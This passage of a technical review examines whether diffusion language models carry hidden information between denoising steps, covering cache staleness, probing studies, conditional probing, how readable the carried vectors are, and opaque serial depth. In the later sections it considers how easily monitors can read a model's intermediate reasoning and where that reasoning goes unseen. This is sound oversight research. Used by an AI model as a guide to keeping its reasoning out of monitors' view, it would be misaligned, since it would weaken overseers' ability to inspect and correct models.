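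In a stricter version, researchers would also train a second copy of MetaState, giving every example the memory of an unrelated example. This copy would have the same parameter count, data and number of training steps as the first, and would have time to learn to ignore the useless memory. The score difference between the two copies would measure how much the relevant contents of memory add.

### Caches that act as memory

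A reused cache can also act as a memory, because it can make the output depend on the order in which the sampler filled the positions. To see how much a cache changes the output, a researcher can compare cached decoding with full recomputation:

1. Run the model without a cache, always taking the most likely token. Record which position it fills at each step, and with which token.
2. Run the model with the cache and the same settings.
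3. Find the first step at which the two runs fill different positions or choose different tokens, and compare their probabilities there.
4. Make the cached run follow the recorded choices from then on, and keep comparing the probabilities at each step.

Until the first disagreement, the two runs have the same canvas, so apart from rounding, any difference in their probabilities comes from the cache. After that, their canvases differ too. Following the recorded choices keeps the canvases the same to the end.

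The recorded run serves the same purpose as the full-denoising reference trajectory that Jin, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *TraceQuery*. Their trajectory lists the order in which the uncached model fills positions but omits the tokens, which the test above also needs. They found that cached runs often fill positions in a different order even when the predicted tokens agree. If the uncached model has confidences of 0.91 and 0.90 at two positions, an error of only 0.02 in the cached run can reverse their order.

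In a second experiment, they took problems that the uncached model had solved and made a cached run follow the reference order partway. The longer it followed the reference, the more often it reached the right answer. They infer that stale activations do damage mainly by changing the run's route, and that many errors leave the next choice unchanged. The experiment is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because they selected problems on which the reference route was known to work. On those problems no other route can do better, including one taken by an uncached model with a different random seed. Running the same number of uncached variations would show how much of the loss in accuracy is specific to caching.

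Scores also vary considerably with the caching method. For the instruct version of LLaDA on GSM8K, Jin and colleagues report 76.3% with full recomputation, 73.4% with dLLM-Cache and 52.8% with d2Cache, which refreshes positions chosen partly by the model's confidence. Their own method, TraceQuery, scored 75.1% with about 7% of the computation. It trains a small network to predict which positions the reference run would fill next and, between periodic refreshes, recomputes only those positions.

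Dream's instruct version did better with a stale cache than with full recomputation on two of three benchmarks. With dLLM-Cache, its score rose from 79.2% to 83.7% on GSM8K and from 49.2% to 58.3% on a set of varied reasoning tasks, but fell from 49.4% to 45.7% on HumanEval. The gains may not come from a useful memory. An approximation error could produce them by happening to make the model fill positions in a better order, without carrying any information relevant to the problem.

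### How stale the activations become

Cached activations can carry information about the past only if they differ from what the model would compute now. Amin, Afroz and Nikolopoulos (2026), in *CAI-DLLM*, measured how fast the activations change. Their measure, hidden-state drift, divides the size of the change between adjacent steps by the size of the earlier activations:

$$D^{(t)} = \frac{\lVert h^{(t)} - h^{(t-1)} \rVert_2}{\lVert h^{(t-1)} \rVert_2}$$

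For LLaDA's instruct version on GSM8K, drift was about 2–3% in the early layers and 6–14% in the deeper ones. The changes that Zhong and colleagues report as cosine similarities look smaller but are comparable in size. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a 14% difference, and 0.96 corresponds to 28%.

Amin and colleagues measured freshly computed activations, so their figures estimate the error in a cache that is one step old. Their method refreshes LLaDA's cache every 16 steps. If activations changed by 10% at each step in unrelated directions, a cache 15 steps old would be off by about 39%. If every change were in the same direction, it would be off by 150%. The actual error should fall between these for most of a run, though tokens settle at very different rates. Positions where the first step's top choice had a probability above 0.5 became stable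 after about 5 steps, while those below 0.25 took 30 to 50.

Drift does not measure whether the difference matters to the output, and a large error may not depend on the past in any useful way. Suppose the uncached model gives "eggs" a probability of 80% at some position. Two cached runs have reached the same canvas by filling its words in different orders, and both give "eggs" 70%. The cache has introduced an error of ten percentage points, but the error is the same for both orders, so the output can't be used to tell them apart. If the two runs gave 70% and 90%, their average would match the uncached model, yet the output would depend on the order. With both orders equally likely, the carry-over would be about 0.05 bits.

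The difference between cached and uncached output is the total effect of caching. Comparing outputs from two cached histories measures the part of that effect that depends on the past. That part counts as useful memory only if, on average, it improves the model's probabilities for correct tokens by more than random errors of the same size would.

The evidence for MetaState has the same problem. Xia and colleagues ran all their evaluations with Fast-dLLM's cache, so the baseline already carried stale activations, and some of the gain may come from correcting them. Zhong and colleagues tested their channel with and without a cache. On Countdown, the base version of LLaDA gained 10.2 points without a cache and 10.5 with one. On GSM8K, it gained 14.5 points without a cache and 12.1 with one. Their channel evidently does more than correct errors caused by the cache.

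Some developers now train models to depend on activations saved from earlier denoising steps. In *Time-Anchored Diffusion Language Models*, Paul, Rout and colleagues (2026) split a model into light parts that run at every step and a compute-heavy part that runs once every few steps. The compute-heavy part produces an anchor, and a small network combines the stored anchor with fresh activations until the next refresh. The prediction has the form $x_\theta(z_t, z_{t'})$, where $z_t$ is the current canvas and $z_{t'}$ is the earlier one that produced the anchor. The researchers expect the anchor to hold lasting properties of the text, such as its intent or an intermediate plan.

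They applied this to DiffusionGemma by training a network of 3.1 million parameters, and report 49–79% more text per second with accuracy preserved. Equal accuracy shows that the model can tolerate an old anchor, but not that the anchor holds a plan, since the small network may have learned to correct outdated activations. A direct test would compute a new anchor from the current canvas at selected steps and compare the resulting output with the output from the stored anchor. The anchor also doesn't pass through DiffusionGemma's embedding table, so nobody can read it as a weighted list of words the way Engels and colleagues read the self-conditioning matrix.

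## What probes of earlier steps can show

Designers add memories because they expect old activations to hold something useful. Probes can partly test this. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, without changing the model. If a probe can predict from the activations at step 10 whether the finished answer will be correct, those activations contain information about the answer. That alone doesn't mean step 11 receives the information, because a plain masked model discards its activations between steps.

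### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, trained such probes on the instruct versions of LLaDA and Dream. Each model wrote its answers in 128 steps. They saved the activations at seven of these steps, from step 0, when the answer is all masks, to step 127, the last. They divided the answer into four equal stretches, averaged the activations within each, and reduced each average to 64 numbers. For every layer and stretch, they trained a separate logistic regression to predict whether the finished answer would be correct, and they reported the best one.

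The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ranges below cover the two models.

| Task | AUC at step 0 | AUC at late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Writing data in a required format (JSON) | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
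| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

On the last three tasks the gain was about 0.08 to 0.11. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.53 to 0.58, a little above 0.5 because the best of many such probes usually beats 0.5 by chance. Choosing the layer and stretch on separate data lowered the scores of probes trained on the real labels by only 0.01 on average.

The scores at step 0 have little to do with diffusion. Every run on a given prompt starts from the same masks, so the activations at step 0 depend only on the prompt, and a probe can learn from them only which prompts tend to be easy. Chiu and Liu tested this with Qwen 2.5, the autoregressive model that Dream's developers started from. A probe on Qwen's activations at the last token of the prompt predicted success on GSM8K with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.71 for both diffusion models. They also used the probe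 at step 1 to choose the most promising of five random seeds for each JSON prompt, but this did not improve the results.

Chiu and Liu say that autoregressive models lack the later gain. But their autoregressive probe stopped at the end of the prompt, so they didn't test whether its score would also rise as the model wrote its answer. It probably would, since a half-written solution contains mistakes that a prompt doesn't. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diffusion from that of repeated refinement in general.

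In a stateless model, the gain cannot come from memory. Let $h_s$ be the activations at step $s$, $V_t$ the visible state at a later step $t$, and $Y$ any output after that. The only route from one to the other is

$$h_s \rightarrow V_{s+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow V_t \rightarrow Y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(Y; h_s \mid V_t) = 0$$

Anything the activations at step 10 contributed to the answer either reached the canvas as tokens or could be recomputed from the canvas. Probe scores should rise across steps because the network rereads the draft at every step and the draft keeps growing.

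Probe scores reflect how easily a simple classifier can extract correctness from the activations, and are a poor measure of how much information the activations hold. The scores at the last step show this. On GSM8K the models had 512 positions to fill in 128 steps, or four per step, so by the last step nearly the whole answer was on the canvas, and anyone who did the arithmetic could tell whether it was right. The probes still reached only about 0.8, because a simple classifier can't check a solution.

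### The same probe with a cache

A model that reuses a cache carries state between denoising steps, so comparing probes with and without the cache could in principle reveal something about memory. In *Fast & Faithful* (University of Maryland, undated), Aggarwal, Pathak and Gadde ran LLaDA on GSM8K with 64 steps, once normally and once with dLLM-Cache. At every step they averaged the last layer's activations and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

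| | Without cache | With dLLM-Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on GSM8K | 39.7% | 36.8% |
| Always predicting "incorrect" | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| Probe accuracy, average of first 32 steps | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Probe accuracy, average of last 32 steps | 73.0% | 69.5% |
| Probe accuracy, last step | 83.5% | 76.0% |

Aggarwal and colleagues compare the probes with a 50% chance level and conclude that correctness information appears early. The second row, calculated from the first, is a fairer baseline if the probes' test problems had the same share of correct answers. The early probes beat it by about four points without the cache and one point with it, which is weak evidence that they detect anything beyond the difficulty of the question.

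The gap at the last step looks more substantial, but it has at least two possible explanations. The cached activations may represent the answer less clearly, or the cached model may have written different answers whose correctness is harder to judge. Because the two versions produced different text, the experiment doesn't separate these effects. To do so, a researcher could pass the canvases from the cached run through the uncached network and train probes on both sets of activations with the same labels. This would parallel the earlier comparison between cached decoding and full recomputation.

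Aggarwal and colleagues also trained probes to predict the numerical answer, but these failed badly. They scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The best score without the cache was −16.7, at step 1, and the mean over all steps was −45. They infer that the activations don't encode the number linearly. Missing information can't explain this result, because the model had usually written its answer on the canvas by the last step.

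### Denoising progress

Correctness depends on the whole text, so it's hard to say how much of it a reader of the canvas could already see. The progress of a run is a much simpler target. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, a study from Sapienza University of Rome, EPFL and NVIDIA, asked whether masked models keep track of how far denoising has gone, even though nobody gives the network a step number. They defined progress as the fraction of answer positions already filled:

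$$\tau_t = 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{M}(x_t)|}{L}$$

where $\mathcal{M}(x_t)$ is the set of masked positions and $L$ is the length of the answer. They trained a small neural network for each layer of LLaDA 1.5 and Dream to predict $\tau$ from the activations at a single position. In LLaDA the $R^2$ stayed above 0.5 at every layer. Activations at masked positions gave slightly better predictions than those at filled ones.

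The finding shows that one position's activations somehow reflect the state of the whole answer. It is not evidence of memory between steps, because the masks can be counted from the current input, and the network evidently does something similar on each pass.

A uniform-noise model would make a better test, because its canvas doesn't show how many tokens the sampler has accepted. If a probe on DiffusionGemma's activations could estimate that number much better than a probe on activations computed from the canvas alone, the difference would plausibly reflect information that came through the matrix.

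### Scratchpads that last one step

Two other studies find that diffusion models compute at positions whose tokens mean nothing, but this is not evidence of memory between steps. Breckner and Schuster (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS*, studied end-of-sequence tokens, which a model writes to fill unused space after its answer. They tested LLaDA 1.5, Dream and LLaDA 2.0-mini on sums of up to six numbers, small Sudoku puzzles, and stories in which objects move between boxes.

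Giving the models more space than their answers needed usually improved accuracy. More space also meant more denoising steps, so Breckner and Schuster held the number of masks and steps constant and added between 1 and 128 end-of-sequence tokens to the starting canvas. On Sudoku, going from 1 to 128 tokens raised LLaDA 1.5's accuracy by 10% and Dream's by 3%. On the box stories, most of the gain came from adding a second token. LLaDA 2.0-mini hardly benefited, and with many added tokens it stopped producing answers.

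They then tested whether these positions hold intermediate work on the problem. They ran the model on a second problem, such as the same story with a question about a different box. They copied the activations of 16 end-of-sequence tokens from that run into the run on the first problem, at the same layer. LLaDA 1.5's output often changed to the second problem's answer. On the sums, most of Dream's outputs matched neither answer, but more of the rest matched the second problem's answer than the first's.

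Breckner and Schuster copied the activations and read the answer within a single pass, without stepwise decoding, so the experiment shows storage within a step. An end-of-sequence token is the same for every problem, so the next step has to refill the scratchpad from the prompt and the canvas. If a researcher copied the activations at one step of a normal run, any effect on later steps would have to come from the words the sampler chose at that step.

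*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* reports a similar effect at masked positions. Latent tokens are positions where the model makes a prediction but the sampler leaves a mask. To measure their value, the researchers trained a second set of small models in which masked positions could not attend to one another. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives where given a list of clues. The second set processed about half as many tokens. In a third kind of model, the researchers could vary how many latent tokens took part without retraining, and Sudoku accuracy rose as more took part.

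Again, the predictions help within the pass that computes them. The study supports Xia and colleagues' complaint about wasted work, but it provides no evidence that masked models lose information between steps.

### Comparing old activations with recomputed ones

To detect memory, a probe has to show that earlier activations add something to what the network could compute now. A researcher could test this as follows:

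1. Run the model on many prompts. For each, save the activations at an earlier step and the canvas at a later one.
2. Pass the saved canvas through the network with any hidden state emptied, and save the recomputed activations.
3. Train one probe on the recomputed activations, and a second on the recomputed and earlier activations together. Both predict the same property of the later output.
4. Score both probes on new prompts and subtract.

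This is an application of conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed for studying the layers of language models. The quantity they calculate is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\, \phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\, \mathbf{0}])$$

where $B$ is the baseline (here the recomputed activations), $\phi(X)$ is the representation under study (here the earlier activations), and the zeros fill the space where $\phi(X)$ would go. If Perf is the average log probability that the probe gives to the right label, the difference comes out in bits.

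Training a separate probe on each set of activations and comparing the scores could miss information that only the earlier activations hold. The earlier activations lack every token that arrived since, so they would usually score worse than the recomputed ones even if they held something extra. Hewitt and colleagues met the same problem when they measured how much the second layer of ELMo, an older language model, contributes to identifying parts of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. Subtracting separate scores gave 0.16 bits, and conditional probing gave 0.20.

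The choice of label also matters. Activations from step 5 contain information about which positions were still masked at that step, which often can't be recovered from the canvas at step 20. A probe for the order in which the sampler filled positions would therefore do better with the step 5 activations than with the step 20 canvas alone, even if the model were stateless. Only labels that describe the later output, such as the next token or the final answer, can provide evidence of carry-over.

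### Why a stateless control is necessary

In a stateless model the true surplus for any later output is zero, but a real probe can report a positive one. The reason is that probes measure usable information, a concept from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Ordinary mutual information ignores how hard it is to extract a message. An encrypted battle plan carries as much information about the plan as the decrypted version, though an enemy without the key learns nothing from it. The 2020 theory restricts the reader to a chosen family of functions $\mathcal{V}$, such as linear classifiers. Hewitt and colleagues extend it to information beyond a baseline:

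$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

Here $R$ is the representation under study, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the uncertainty that remains with the best predictor in the family. If the family contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary conditional mutual information, which is the definition of carry-over. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

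Suppose a model's final answer will be whether two letters on the canvas match. Each letter is A or B, and all four pairs are equally common. At step 10 the canvas shows only the first letter. The network computes from the prompt whether the second will match it, and one of its activations is 1 if so and 0 if not. The sampler then writes the second letter.

At step 11 both letters are on the canvas, so the carry-over is zero. A linear probe may still fail to detect whether they match. If its inputs are the first letter and the second letter, it needs a weighted sum that is high for AA and BB and low for AB and BA. No such sum exists, because the scores for AA and BB always add up to the same total as the scores for AB and BA. The probe therefore does no better than chance, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding the activation from step 10 makes the probe correct every time, so conditional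 probing would show a surplus of 1 bit even though the carry-over is zero.

A real network would probably recompute the comparison at step 11, but not necessarily in the layer the researcher chose. Zhong and colleagues applied LLaDA's output layer to each of its intermediate layers and found that the early ones could barely predict the final text, while the late ones did much better. Comparing last-layer activations from step 10 with early-layer activations from step 11 would therefore produce a large false surplus. Some false surplus can remain even when the layers match, because the two steps give the probe two imperfect readings of the same fact, and combining them can reduce its errors.

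The remedy is to run the same procedure on a stateless model and treat any surplus it shows as the method's error. For dLLM-Cache, and for Zhong and colleagues' variant that trains only the added parts, the control is plain LLaDA. DiffusionGemma has no such control, because it may perform poorly with a matrix of zeros.

If the cached model showed a surplus of 0.08 bits and the uncached one 0.06, only the 0.02-bit difference would suggest memory. Even that difference is approximate, because the two versions write different text and their false surpluses may not be equal. Repeating the test with larger probes, and enough data to train them, would help, because a false surplus should shrink towards zero as the probe improves, while a genuine one should level off above zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which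 a representation may hold a lot of information but encode it so nonlinearly that a simple probe can use little of it. A surplus of zero with a linear probe therefore doesn't rule out memory.

Comparing the surplus at different steps needs further care, because the amount left to predict changes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score against a floor, which is what some declared simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

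$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, then tested them on noisier data. The largest model's probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but this does not show that its representation got worse. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 82% of the available range, up from 78%. Conditional probing was also misleading without a correction for the floor and ceiling, since the gain it reported roughly halved.

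For carry-over, the floor is how well the visible state alone predicts the target, and the ceiling is how well the visible and hidden states predict it together. The floor approaches the ceiling as the canvas fills, so a surplus over the floor that shrinks from step 10 to step 40 may only reflect the narrowing gap between them. In a stateless model the floor and ceiling are equal, so the ratio of the surplus to that gap is undefined.

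### Decodable and used

A surplus larger than the stateless control's would be good evidence that later output depends on something the program passed forward. But the probe may have read something else, for example if a researcher trained it on a middle layer that the program discards and whose contents only resemble what the cache or memory holds.

The gap is wider when the probe's label is a fact, such as the subtotal of a sum, instead of an output. DiffusionGemma's matrix might contain the subtotal while the next step doesn't use it and adds the numbers again from the prompt. Garg cites three earlier papers for the point that a model need not use what a probe can decode. To test whether the model uses the subtotal, a researcher has to change it in the matrix and see whether the final answer changes to match. Aggarwal and colleagues proposed such edits, including altering a partial calculation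 in the middle of a run, but left them for later work.

Rulli and colleagues edited the signal they had decoded, though within a single pass. They averaged the activations at each level of progress, then replaced the average for the current level with the average for another. At layer 29 of LLaDA, shifting the signal towards a later stage made the model more confident in its predictions, and shifting it towards an earlier stage made it less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect on confidence and altered the predictions about half as much.

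The same edit in the early layers had little more effect than a random one. Rulli and colleagues made the edit at layer 6 and tracked the probes' estimates of progress through the later layers. Unless they pushed the signal to an extreme, the estimates returned almost to their original values by the last layers, presumably because the network recomputed its progress from the masks. The network could likewise undo an edit to a subtotal in a carried vector.

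## Whether the carried vectors can be read

Anyone who saves the probabilities behind a row of DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning matrix can print the row as a list of words, but the list can be misleading. A word may be the model's prediction of the final text, or the model may be using it for something its ordinary meaning doesn't suggest. Engels and colleagues therefore counted how many of the words are predictions.

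### What the printed words are

They ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and generated up to 1,024 tokens, or four canvases, for each. They turned off early stopping so that every canvas went through all 48 steps. At every step and position they collected tokens in two ways, taking either the eight most likely or all those with a probability above 0.03. These were the strictest truncation settings that had left benchmark scores unchanged. They then compared each token with the finished text and assigned it to the first of these categories that fitted:

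1. Final: the token ended up at that position.
2. Adjacent: it ended up within ten positions on either side.
3. Similar to final: it is one of the 50 nearest neighbours of the final token in the embedding table of Gemma 4 31B, a related model.
4. Similar to adjacent: it is one of the 50 nearest neighbours of a token within ten positions.
5. Other: none of these.

With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the collected tokens fell into the first four categories, even at the earliest steps. The top-8 rule left many more tokens in "other", especially at late steps, when the model gives most of the eight almost no probability. Engels and colleagues think the "other" tokens may be noise but say they can't rule out that they carry reasoning. The truncation results described earlier make it unlikely that they do on the benchmarks.

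The 85% figure excludes positions where no token reaches the 3% threshold, which should be most common at the earliest steps. It therefore covers only guesses the model has already formed. Chat requests are also a weak test, since few of them need long calculations where carrying partial results would help.

### The rate that chance would give

Engels and colleagues give no chance rate to compare with the 85%, and their categories are broad. A token matches if it is one of the 21 final tokens in the surrounding window or one of the 50 nearest neighbours of any of them. At most 21 × 51 = 1,071 tokens can match, or about 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a uniformly random token would almost never match.

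Language models favour common words, though, and common words are likely to turn up in any window of 21. Suppose word frequencies follow Zipf's law across a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so that the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. A word drawn at random from such text would match at least one of 21 other randomly drawn words about 16% of the time, before counting near neighbours. The 1,071 most common words would make up about 66% of the text, so if the near neighbours happened to be exactly those words, chance alone would produce a 66% match.

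The true chance rate probably lies between these figures, but it could be higher at the earliest steps. When the model has not decided what a position will hold, few tokens besides commas, line breaks and words like "the" can reach 3%. So 85% is probably well above chance, but by an unknown amount.

A researcher could measure the chance rate directly by comparing the guesses for each prompt with the finished answer to a different prompt, at the same positions. A stricter test would compare them with a second answer to the same prompt, generated from a different seed. Two answers about photosynthesis share words like "light" and "sugar", so this test would separate guesses about the particular text from guesses based only on its topic.

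### Words without a fixed place

The "adjacent" category exists because of what Engels and colleagues call token smearing, in which the model spreads a word's probability over neighbouring positions until it settles where the word goes. The spread of "bracket" in the code example described earlier is one case. Line breaks and commas smear often, and in the same example the line break covered more positions than "bracket" did. The effect disappears when each token depends directly on the ones before it. When asked for a Collatz sequence, in which an even number is followed by half its value and an odd number by three times its value plus one, the model could not guess more than one number ahead, so no smearing occurred.

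Smearing can make a word that is certain to appear look unlikely. If the model predicts with certainty that "bracket" will appear once, but the word is equally likely at any of 40 positions, its probability at each position is only 0.025, so the 0.03 threshold would exclude it everywhere. Adding the probabilities over the 40 positions gives 1, the expected number of times the word will appear.

Engels and colleagues use a similar sum to estimate the length of an answer. If $p^{(i)}$ is the probability that position $i$ holds padding, the expected length is

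$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i \big(1 - p^{(i)}\big)$$

If the model gives padding no probability at the first 45 positions, 50% at each of the next ten, and 100% after that, the expected length is 45 + 5 = 50 tokens. The researchers asked for different numbers of sentences about photosynthesis and found that this estimate closely tracked the final length after one step and was almost exact two steps later. The length can therefore be read from the predictions, but only by adding them up across the canvas.

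Smearing can also involve whole sequences, as in the earlier mixture of one-digit and two-digit answers to the question about square numbers between 400 and 800. The leading two-digit answer was 12, but the model then switched to 9. Over the next three steps it worked out the square roots of the endpoints and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 is excluded. Sometimes the model instead fails to correct an early guess, even after the reasoning has taken shape. Engels and colleagues compare the mixture to beam search, a method that keeps several candidate texts and drops the weaker ones. They warn that a monitor may struggle to reconstruct the alternatives from intermediate predictions.

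The palindrome task from the August 2026 follow-up study shows why. The two competing sentences have seven words each, so they line up position by position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | All | leaves | fall | when | leaves | fall | all |
| Second sentence | All | for | one | and | one | for | all |

The matrix holds separate probabilities for each position and doesn't record which words belong together. Five positions have two candidates each, so the lists allow 32 different texts, two of which are the sentences in question. Reconstructing two such sentences is easy, but with several alternatives over 100 positions, a reader would need a language model to find the coherent ones. The next denoising step receives the same separate probabilities, so it also has to work out which words go together, using the prompt and the canvas.

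The two sentences also have quite different meanings, so the palindrome may be the first clear example in this model of the kind of mixture that Engels and colleagues looked for but did not find.

### A digit that disappears

In the "Gold" task described earlier, the model must replace a final digit 3 with "Gold". In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, for example, 13 would become "1Gold". The next term, 21, is the sum of 8 and 13, so calculating it requires the 3 that the answer omits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model from Google, cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning first. DiffusionGemma sometimes can, often by writing the 3 first and then replacing it. In some failed runs, "Gold" ranked second or third among the candidates but never replaced the digit. Engels and colleagues suspect that the early, confident prediction of 3 had become fixed.

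They describe the 3 as causally necessary for the later terms, but they only observed the order in which the predictions appeared and did not change any of them. Replacing the 3 with a 7 halfway through a run would test the claim. If the model used the digit, the later terms should contain the errors that a 7 would produce.

The example is also weak evidence that the carried matrix held something the canvas didn't. The sampler usually accepts predictions the model is confident about, so the 3 was probably on the canvas as an ordinary token for several steps, and someone who saved every canvas could have read it there. The example is still good evidence that the final text can leave out a step of the reasoning.

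It also shows a weakness in the token-identity study. The Fibonacci terms after 13 are 21 and 34, so if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, another 3 sits within ten positions of the one that disappears. The study would then classify the working digit as "adjacent", as though the model had only been unsure where to put it. Even without the 34, the 3 would probably count as similar to another digit nearby. In the palindrome task, "leaves" doesn't appear in the final sentence, so the study could easily classify it as "other", though anyone can read it. A token can therefore match the final text and still have been used in a calculation, or differ from it and still be readable.

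Readable snapshots may also leave the reasoning between them unexplained. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose canvas reads "The answer is 8" after one step and "The answer is 7" after the next. A reader can see that the guess changed but has to do more work to find out why. A written chain of thought usually gives the reason, because the model learned to write by imitating people who explain themselves.

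DiffusionGemma writes text out of order, which makes the carried vectors harder to read. When Engels and colleagues asked it for a Python function to find a certain stretch of a list, it wrote the function's name and outline first, then the main loop, then the variables and comments that come earlier in the code. In their post about the work, they still consider the model less algorithmically transparent than a comparable autoregressive one.

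### Tools built for Gemma

Explaining a change from 8 to 7 requires looking at what the network does with the carried vectors during a step. Researchers have developed many tools for this on autoregressive models, and DiffusionGemma began as an autoregressive model. The follow-up study tested whether three of those tools still work on it.

The researchers first compared the two models' activations on the same texts. The similarity fell in later layers, partly because of the further training and partly because DiffusionGemma reads the canvas in both directions. This drop could have made the old tools useless.

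They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to recognise 56 concepts, such as whether a headline is clickbait, and applied the probes unchanged to DiffusionGemma. The probes largely kept their accuracy. Probes trained directly on DiffusionGemma in its two-directional mode did somewhat better, though DiffusionGemma's longer training may explain the difference.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. For each of 11 concepts, the researchers took the difference between Gemma's average activations on contrasting sets of examples, such as happy and unhappy ones. They added this direction at layers 9 to 19 of DiffusionGemma while it completed a neutral prompt, and subtracted it in a second run. A judge who didn't know which run was which had to pick the output steered towards the concept. The directions from Gemma mostly worked on DiffusionGemma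 too.

The third tool, the Jacobian lens, translates an activation in a middle layer into the words it makes more likely. It uses the formula

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\, J_\ell\, h_\ell, \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $h_L$ is the activation at the last layer, and $W_U$ is the table that turns final activations into scores for words. The matrix $J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the last layer, estimated on a large sample of ordinary text. The researchers checked how often the expected intermediate idea, such as a rhyme the model would need one line later, was among the lens's top 20 words. A lens fitted on Gemma largely worked on DiffusionGemma.

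These results suggest that converting Gemma to diffusion preserved much of its internal representations, which would help people who want to monitor DiffusionGemma. They are weaker evidence about half-finished canvases. The probes, for instance, were applied to the last token of complete example texts, while a canvas after two steps is mostly random tokens plus the carried matrix. Engels and colleagues had trouble using a simpler tool on such canvases, the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to its middle layers.

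The lens also showed DiffusionGemma representing a number at a position before the number appears in the text. An autoregressive model can do this only by predicting the number, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In a diffusion model, positions also receive information from later ones on the canvas, so a researcher who looks for a calculation only at or after the numbers involved may miss it.

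### How one assumption changes the depth

To calculate opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a network as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each and count the operations on the longest path. Adding a thousand numbers takes 999 additions but has a depth of 10, because many of them can happen at the same time. The count restarts wherever the path passes through a state that people can read.

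For texts of 256,000 tokens, Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B. DiffusionGemma's depth is 23,571 if its state is readable after every step and 608,016 if it stays unreadable for all 48. The difference between those two depths is about 12,435 per extra step, and the table uses this rate to estimate depths for the more typical runs of 12 to 16 steps.

| Carried state | Steps | Depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
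|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | any | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| Unreadable | 12 | about 160,000 | 7.6 times |
| Unreadable | 16 | about 210,000 | 9.9 times |
| Unreadable | 48 | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

Sheffield and colleagues estimate that standard models will become about 1.22 times as deep each year if training computation keeps growing fivefold annually. At that rate, even the 7.6-fold increase for 12 steps would take about ten years.

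The ratios are more informative than the depths, which are upper bounds and vary with the method. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their automatic tool, while Sheffield and colleagues, who allow more powerful basic operations, reached 1,954. The tool also overcounts in models like Gemma 4 26B A4B, where each token uses only some of the parameters. It counts a sorting operation that exists only for efficiency, which helps explain why this model's figure is higher than the 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B. Tighter bounds for both models could change the ratios.

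A more basic problem is that depth measures the longest path, while the token-identity study reports averages. Suppose 255 of the 256 rows are perfectly readable after every step and one is not. The longest unreadable path can pass through that row at every step, because attention can carry information between it and every other position. The depth, as defined, would still be 28.6 times Gemma's. An average of 85%, or even 99%, therefore doesn't justify the figure of 1.1, which requires every row that matters to be readable.

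The definition is also harsh here because it ignores how much information the path can hold. One row limited to a single token could pass on about 18 bits per step, which is enough for a small number but hardly for a complicated plan.

### Which states count as readable

The choice between 28.6 and 1.1 depends on whether a blend of word vectors counts as text. Sheffield et al. and Brown-Cohen et al. give opposite answers in their appendices.

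Sheffield and colleagues, whose rule DiffusionGemma fails, conclude that autoregressive models also fail it when their chain of thought consists of blended embeddings. For those models, the depth of a single pass is multiplied by the number of reasoning steps, even if the program first samples a few definite tokens and then averages their vectors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think such blends should still count as readable, because they are made of tokens and the training is the same as for ordinary text. They acknowledge that a blend multiplies the possible readings at each position, but cite evidence that only a few of the resulting reasoning paths matter in practice. They also rank six kinds of state by expected readability. The intermediate steps of text diffusion models come second, ahead of chains of thought from models trained by reinforcement learning to solve hard problems. Blended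 chains of thought come fourth.

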